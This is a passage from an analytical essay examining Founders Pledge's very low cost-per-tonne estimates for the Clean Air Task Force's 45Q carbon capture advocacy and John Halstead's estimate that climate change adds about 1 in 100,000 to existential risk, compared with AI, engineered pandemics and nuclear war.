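Ackva and colleagues called their assumptions extremely conservative, and Halstead's source would certainly have put the chance that CATF was essential higher than their 5%. Raising that chance to 50% would cut the cost to about one cent a tonne. They thought the true figure could easily be 10 or 100 times better than their estimate, but they also considered 45Q an unusually successful project and cautiously guessed $1 a tonne for CATF's work on average.

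Giving Green, another group that recommends climate charities, compared its approach with that of Founders Pledge in *Climate recommendations in EA* (2022). The comparison gives a fourth figure, about $0.30 a tonne for CATF's work in the United States, which is probably Halstead's 2018 estimate of $0.29 rounded up. So within a few years, donors could read that CATF avoided a tonne for $0.11, $0.30, $1 or $1.63, depending on which work and which emissions the estimate covered.

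### Could 45Q increase emissions?

All these estimates assume that 45Q either helps or does nothing. In January 2022 a commenter on Giving Green's post argued that it could do harm by keeping coal plants open. A coal plant emits about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If it captures 80% of this and receives $85 a tonne, the level that CATF was then seeking, the credit is worth 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That might be enough to save a plant that would otherwise close because wind and solar power are cheaper. (The 2018 reform set a maximum of $50 a tonne for stored carbon dioxide, which would be worth 4 cents.)

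The commenter's example was Coal Creek, a North Dakota plant that had been due to close and be replaced by wind power. A new developer planned to keep it running and called the tax credits essential.

The effect of the 45Q credit on a coal plant's emissions depends on what would have happened to the plant without it. If the plant would have kept running, capturing 80% of its emissions saves 0.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If wind power would have replaced it, the credit adds the 0.2 kilograms that the plant still emits. The credit therefore reduces emissions on average unless the chance of replacement is above 80%. If the equipment captures only half the emissions, the threshold falls to 50%. It falls further if companies use the carbon dioxide to force more oil out of old fields, as many do.

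Giving Green replied that carbon capture was unlikely to save many coal plants, because the technology had never worked well on them. It supported 45Q as a way to develop CCS for cement, chemicals and other industries with few alternatives. The commenter then asked why CATF didn't lobby for a smaller credit limited to industry. This was a fair question, especially because the study behind the 11-cent estimate covered only coal and gas power.

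Ackva answered that the estimate had not driven any of Founders Pledge's grants. He described such calculations as "clearly wrong" and said they were meant to illustrate a logic, in particular the large difference between local and global effects. The Climate Fund made two grants to CATF, one after Joe Biden's election and one for expansion abroad, and neither was specifically for carbon capture. He also thought CATF mattered even though fossil fuel companies were lobbying for 45Q, because Democrats might dismiss the policy if no credible environmental group supported it.

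The reply is convincing about the grants, but the estimates still influenced what Founders Pledge told donors. Ackva said in his 2020 talk that CATF could "very likely" avoid a tonne for $1, and probably for less. The claim that a donation does 100 times as much as eleven electric cars also depends on a very low cost per tonne.

Another figure in the same discussion is a reason to distrust the whole method. Giving Green had estimated that the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, avoided a tonne of emissions for $0.22. But Sunrise's national organisation had at times opposed carbon capture, which CATF had spent years promoting. If similar calculations make both groups look extremely cost-effective, they don't help much in choosing between them.

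### What happened to carbon capture and the charities

In 2022, Congress raised the 45Q tax credit to $85 a tonne for stored carbon dioxide. In 2025, it kept the credit while cutting support for wind and solar power, and raised the rate for carbon dioxide used in oil recovery to $85 too. Support from both parties has helped the policy last.

Petra Nova, which closed in 2020 and reopened in 2023, was still the only large American power plant with carbon capture in 2025. The 23 gigawatts needed to halve the cost by 2030 can no longer be built in time. Coal Creek was still burning coal in 2025 without capturing its emissions, which is worse than the outcome the commenter had feared, although 45Q may not be the main reason.

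Carbon capture has done better in industry. A fertiliser plant in Louisiana began capturing up to 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2025, and 45Q helps to pay for it. But making ammonia produces a nearly pure stream of carbon dioxide, so engineers can learn little from the project about capturing it from cement works or power stations, which is harder. The first full-scale capture plant at a cement works opened in Norway the same year, with heavy government support. Carbon capture is becoming useful where Halstead thought it would be needed most, but there is little sign that 45Q has made it much cheaper.

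CATF's reputation has held up better than the forecasts. SoGive gave it a tentative gold rating and CfRN a silver one. Giving Green (2022) recommended CATF for the third year running and thought it could use more money well. Neither evaluator independently measured CATF's cost per tonne. SoGive reviewed Halstead's estimate and broadly agreed with it, while Giving Green quoted Founders Pledge's figures and was still working on its own. CATF has grown from a group with a budget in the low millions into an international organisation, so an extra dollar probably achieves less than it did in 2018.

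Founders Pledge has continued to publish very low cost estimates. An impact report quoted under the forum post *I donated $35 to offset my carbon footprint for this year* said it expected $14.89 million in grants from its Climate Fund to avoid 102 million tonnes, or about 15 cents a tonne. A commenter replied that robust, verifiable offsets cost at least $100. The two figures measure different things, because an offset pays for a particular tonne, while advocacy tries to change policy and may fail. But the 102 million tonnes are a forecast by the organisation that chose the grants, and nobody has measured them.

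The 45Q estimate doesn't cover much of the fund's current work. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge: Climate Change Fund* lists recent grants for deep geothermal energy, a pro-nuclear grassroots movement and a plan to run old coal plants on clean heat. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) puts the year's grantmaking at $40 million, with at least as much planned for 2026. Much of the report concerns political risk in the United States. The fund began the year defending existing climate policies and later turned to building support among conservatives through groups such as DEPLOY/US.

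Founders Pledge now advises donors to give to the fund first, and lists CATF as a "robust recommendation" for those who prefer to choose a charity themselves. It says such charities are not the most typical recipients of the fund's money, which often goes to narrow projects that individuals could not easily support. Estimating the value of these grants may be even harder than it was for 45Q. When a grant helps save a policy from repeal, the emissions it avoids depend on how likely repeal was and how soon a later government would have restored the policy.

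## How does Halstead compare climate change with AI and other existential risks?

Halstead thinks climate change is far less likely to end civilisation than AI or engineered pandemics. His best guess is that it adds about 1 in 100,000 to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures he uses for the other dangers, puts the risk from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10. On that figure, AI would remain the bigger risk even if Halstead's climate estimate were a thousand times too low. His case for ranking nuclear war above climate change is weaker.

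In 2020 the Founders Pledge researchers had not settled how climate change compares with other existential risks. Ackva said in a talk that year that climate change was unlikely to cause extinction directly, but he called its indirect risk, the risk it adds by making other dangers such as great-power war more likely, a research frontier. Halstead examined both direct and indirect risk in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023), a report of more than 400 pages that first appeared in August 2022. Its nineteen reviewers included climate scientists, economists and Ackva.

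### How much warming does he expect?

Halstead thought the most likely warming under 2022 policies was about 2.7 degrees, with a 5% chance of 4 degrees. He now put the chance of 6 degrees, which had once seemed to be above 10%, at well below 1%. Cheaper clean technology and stronger policies had made the highest emissions scenario implausible, and scientists had become more certain about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

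The worst case had also become less extreme. Some researchers had assumed fossil fuels still held 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon, but companies could recover only 1 to 3 trillion. Burning 3 trillion tonnes would most likely warm the planet by 7 degrees, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5. To burn that much, companies would need to turn coal into gas underground, a technique that has failed commercially for a century, and clean technologies that already have heavy support would have to stall. Halstead put the chance of all this at 1 in 500,000.

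He reached that figure by assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance that people would burn everything if technology stagnated. This implies a chance of about 1 in 500 that decarbonisation stalls indefinitely. One reviewer thought 1 in 100 was more plausible than 1 in 1,000, which would raise the overall chance to 1 in 50,000. Halstead mentioned the disagreement but kept his own number.

He also expected climate policy to get stronger, and cited the Inflation Reduction Act, which the US Senate passed while he was writing. In 2025, Congress cut much of that law's support for wind and solar power, and the UN Environment Programme still expected 2.8 degrees of warming under existing policies. Progress has been slower than he hoped, but the expected warming is still far below the levels in his extinction scenarios.

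### Could warming cause extinction directly?

Halstead expected that even with 4 degrees of warming, people would eat more on average than they do today, because improvements in farming would outweigh the damage. He thought crops in the main food-producing regions could survive 10 degrees, and that only warming of more than 20 degrees would completely destroy production there. He acknowledged that there is little research on farming beyond 4.4 degrees.

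The economic models Halstead trusted most add up the damage sector by sector. They estimate that 4 degrees of warming would leave world output around 5% lower than it would be without climate change. If income per person would otherwise have quadrupled, it would instead rise to 3.8 times today's level. Other economists estimate the damage from how output responds to unusual weather. The best-known study of this kind puts the loss at about 23%, which would leave income at 3.1 times today's level. Halstead conceded that the sector models leave out tipping points and effects on economic growth. He also stressed that many people in poor countries could end up worse off than they are now, whatever happens to average income.

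A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The most extreme one Halstead considered involves clouds. In some models, once carbon dioxide passes 1,200 parts per million (it was 415 when he wrote), changes in cloud cover add 8 degrees of warming to the 5 that would already have occurred by then. He thought this could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people.

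He then made three rough calculations of the risk of extinction:

| Route to extinction | Chance that emissions get high enough | Chance of extinction if they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway greenhouse effect | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |
| Warming of about 10 degrees | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 million |
| Abrupt change in clouds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |

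Whether the second column is optimistic or pessimistic depends on whom one asks, but the third is pessimistic by Halstead's own standards. He took the 1 in 10 from an expert whose estimate he considered too high, and he doubted that 10 degrees would kill everyone. All three results depend on the chance of very high emissions, which is their weak point. With the reviewer's figure, the first two become ten times as likely. Halstead wrote that he struggled to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000, but if the chance of passing 1,200 parts per million rose in proportion, the third result would be 1 in 20,000.

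In the forum discussion of *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a commenter, Noah, questioned Halstead's figure of a trillion tonnes for the carbon in permafrost. That figure covers only the top three metres of soil, and the paper Halstead cited gives 1.7 to 2 trillion tonnes when deeper deposits are included. The total matters less than how quickly the carbon escapes and whether it escapes as carbon dioxide or methane. But Halstead agreed with Noah that the models used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change leave out many tipping points, which is a reason to be wary of a risk estimate as low as 1 in 5 million.

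Halstead cited a 1–5% chance that 4 degrees of warming would cause the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northwards, and thought the models probably understated it. In 2025, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continue beyond 2100. The circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. Jonathan Baker and colleagues found the same year that it weakened in 34 models but did not collapse completely this century, even under extreme conditions. The two findings are compatible because most of the shutdowns come after 2100. A collapse would not kill everyone, but Halstead expected it to weaken the Indian monsoon, and India is central to his estimate of indirect risk.

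### How could warming lead to a great-power war?

Halstead considered four ways in which climate change might cause war between countries: disputes over water, economic damage, civil conflict and migration.

Countries rarely fight over water. According to research Halstead cites, the only outright water war on record took place 4,500 years ago between two Mesopotamian cities, while countries signed more than 3,600 water treaties between 805 and 1984. The evidence on whether economic hardship leads to war is mixed, and some of the most severe wars in history began after long periods of growth.

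Civil conflict is a more convincing link. In one study, a civil war made a military dispute between two countries 50–80% more likely. Refugees can also cause tension, and in another study an extra 100,000 refugees raised the risk of a dispute between two neighbours from 1.2% to about 2.2%. But most people who move because of the weather stay in their own country, and their moves are often short.

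These effects are strongest in poor, hot countries that depend on farming, unlike the United States, China or Russia. Halstead could not see how a warmer climate would much affect a conflict over Taiwan or NATO expansion. India and Pakistan were the most plausible case. They have nuclear weapons and a long-running dispute over Kashmir, and about 40% of workers in each country are in agriculture.

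Halstead noted that the commission that manages the Indus river had survived two wars between India and Pakistan. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that set up the commission, and in May the two countries fought for four days. The cause was terrorism and an old territorial dispute, which fits his view that climate is a minor factor in conflict. But the treaty was more fragile than he had assumed, and without it, droughts and floods on the Indus could be more dangerous.

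### Where does the 1 in 100,000 come from?

Halstead estimated the indirect risk by multiplying the existential risk from great-power war by the share of that risk that climate change might cause. He assumed that climate change mattered only for India's conflicts with Pakistan and China. His best guess for the indirect risk was 1 in 100,000, and his pessimistic estimate was 1 in 1,000.

He published some of the inputs to the pessimistic estimate. In that estimate, climate change causes a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and civil conflict causes 20% of the risk of war between the two countries, so climate change causes about 7% of the risk of war. Such a war would account for 10% of the danger that great-power war adds through AI, 30% of what it adds through engineered pandemics, and 20% of what it adds through other new technologies.

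These inputs are enough for a rough reconstruction. Stephen Clare, a researcher at the Forethought Foundation, estimated that great-power war carries a 1–2% risk of existential catastrophe this century. Take the higher figure and divide it between the three technologies in proportion to Ord's estimates for each. India and Pakistan then account for about 16% of the total:

2% × 16% × 7% ≈ 1 in 5,000

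Halstead's pessimistic estimate is five times as high, so he must have made other pessimistic assumptions, perhaps about India and China. His best guess is one-twentieth of the reconstruction. Cutting each of the three numbers to a little over a third of its value would produce his best guess, and nobody knows any of them that precisely. The inputs he actually used were in a separate online model, but a reader who later looked for it found that it had been deleted and that Forethought had no backup.

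Halstead warned that such models can create false precision, and said there was almost no literature on many of the inputs. He still thought it better to publish numbers that people could dispute than to leave the judgement vague. That is reasonable, but his summary gives 1 in 100,000 as the total indirect risk, even though the calculation covers only great-power war. He acknowledged elsewhere that extreme warming would make it harder to recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic, but did not quantify this effect.

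Halstead's best guess is also so low that even a small chance of error could outweigh it. If there is a 1% chance that he has missed something important, and the true risk in that case is 1%, this possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk, ten times his best guess. His pessimistic estimate is therefore a better basis for comparing climate change with other dangers.

### AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war

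Halstead did not make his own estimates for the other dangers. In his chapter on war he took them from Ord's book *The Precipice*:

| Danger | Existential risk | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | Ord, next 100 years |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | Ord, next 100 years |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | Ord, next 100 years |
| Climate change | 0.1% | Ord, next 100 years |
| Climate change through great-power war | 0.001%, or 0.1% if pessimistic | Halstead |

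He supported the ranking with surveys and forecasts. In a 2017 survey of AI researchers, the median answers implied about a 4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected AI to outperform people at all relevant tasks by 2042. They gave a 7% chance that synthetic biology would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100, a 0.7% chance that it would kill more than 95%, and an 8% chance of thermonuclear war by 2070.

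Halstead argued the climate side of the comparison in great detail but largely took the size of the other risks as given. This hardly affects the result for AI, because even the survey's 4% is 40 times his pessimistic estimate for climate change, and AI has advanced quickly since he wrote. Readers who think the existential risk from AI is negligible will reject the ranking, and his 400 pages on the climate can't settle that disagreement.

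The comparison with nuclear war is closer. Ord estimates that nuclear war and climate change pose the same existential risk, and the two are also equal on Halstead's pessimistic estimate. Nuclear war is a higher priority than climate change only on Halstead's best guess, or if factors other than the size of the risk favour it.

### Does the ranking depend on scale or neglectedness?

Halstead prioritised nuclear war over climate change because it is more neglected. He called climate change one of the most important problems in the world, but thought other risks were "more pressing on the margin because they are so neglected". Philanthropists were spending about $10 billion a year on climate change, and society as a whole about $1 trillion. He asked readers to imagine how bad things would be if only a few hundred people worked on climate change and donors gave a few million dollars. He wrote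 that the other risks were in that position or worse. This overstates the neglect of some of them, since governments spend billions of dollars a year preparing for pandemics, but they are still more neglected than climate change.

He also argued from scale, since he thought the total risk from climate change was well below the direct risk from the others. Suppose, for example, that AI poses a 10% risk and receives $100 million a year in donations, while climate change poses a 0.1% risk and receives $10 billion. If progress is equally hard on both, AI is ahead by a factor of 100 on scale and another 100 on neglectedness, so a donation to reduce AI risk does 10,000 times as much good. With only one of these advantages, it would still do 100 times as much. Work on AI could therefore take priority over climate change even if it were no more neglected, but on Ord's figures the priority of work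 on nuclear war depends on neglectedness.

Halstead added that his ranking holds even for people who care only about those alive today. A 7% chance of losing a tenth of humanity means at least 56 million expected deaths. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills about that many people in 22 years, according to figures Ackva gave in 2020. If only people alive today count, engineered pandemics are not clearly a bigger problem than fossil fuels, so it matters more that far fewer people are working on them.

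Neglectedness counts against climate change as a whole in this comparison, whereas in Halstead's charity research it favoured advanced nuclear power and carbon capture over solar and wind. The reasoning is the same in both cases, but the connection is an inference. Halstead mentions the Founders Pledge climate fund in his report to show that he wants more money for climate work, and he says he would like other risks to receive comparable attention without taking any away from the climate.

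Another problem with comparing whole causes is that the result depends on how each cause is defined. Climate change is crowded if it includes every solar farm, but nuclear power receives very little philanthropic funding. War is not neglected if it includes military budgets, but few donors fund work on relations between India and Pakistan. A score for a whole cause is a poor guide to the best project within it. Halstead's 2018 ranking avoided some of this problem by scoring types of climate work separately. To choose between climate change and AI, a donor would have to compare the best available grants in each, which Halstead did not do in 2022.

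### Did he overlook systemic risk?

One forum commenter objected that Halstead had ignored systemic and cascading risks, in which one failure sets off others across food supplies, finance and politics. The commenter said he should have engaged with peer-reviewed papers by SJ Beard and colleagues (2021), Catherine Richards and colleagues (2021) and Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022). They also asked why he was so sure that great-power war was the main indirect effect.

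Halstead replied that much of his report was about cascades, such as the chain from climate change to civil conflict, political instability and war between countries. He asked what a different approach would have added. He said he had reviewed the scientific literature on each relevant topic, formed a view and revised it after comments from reviewers, who were free to point out anything he had missed. The commenter answered that this was not a theoretical framework.

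Halstead did study cascades, but he followed one causal chain at a time. Several shocks at once could be worse than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if harvests failed in several regions in the same year, exporters might ban food sales just as indebted governments needed to buy more. His model does not include this kind of interaction. The critics did not show that including it would raise the risk to near Ord's figure for AI.

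Halstead's strongest reply compared climate change with other problems. By ordinary economic measures, he argued, bad housing regulation, mispriced water, immigration restrictions and the drug war do about as much damage as climate change. If climate change added between 0.01 and 1 percentage point to existential risk through cascades, he said, each of those problems should too, and together they would make doom almost certain. But this argument works only at the top of the range. He named 11 such problems, and at 0.01 points each they would add about 0.1 points, which is plausible. Housing regulation is also unlikely to cause harvests to fail on several continents in the same year, so its economic cost is a poor guide to how much it could destabilise the world.

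Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 that readers of Halstead and other longtermists come away with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". This is a one-sided description of Halstead's report. He expected less warming than people once feared and thought average living standards would keep rising. But he also wrote that warming would do the most harm to people who had done the least to cause it, and that there was a clear moral responsibility not to impose this harm on them.

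Existential risk is also a narrow measure of how bad climate change could be. Luke Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, argues that existing definitions of "existential" are not useful for assessing such threats. A famine that killed 500 million people would add almost nothing to Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 if the survivors eventually recovered. He would agree that the famine was terrible, but he did not intend the estimate to measure that kind of harm.
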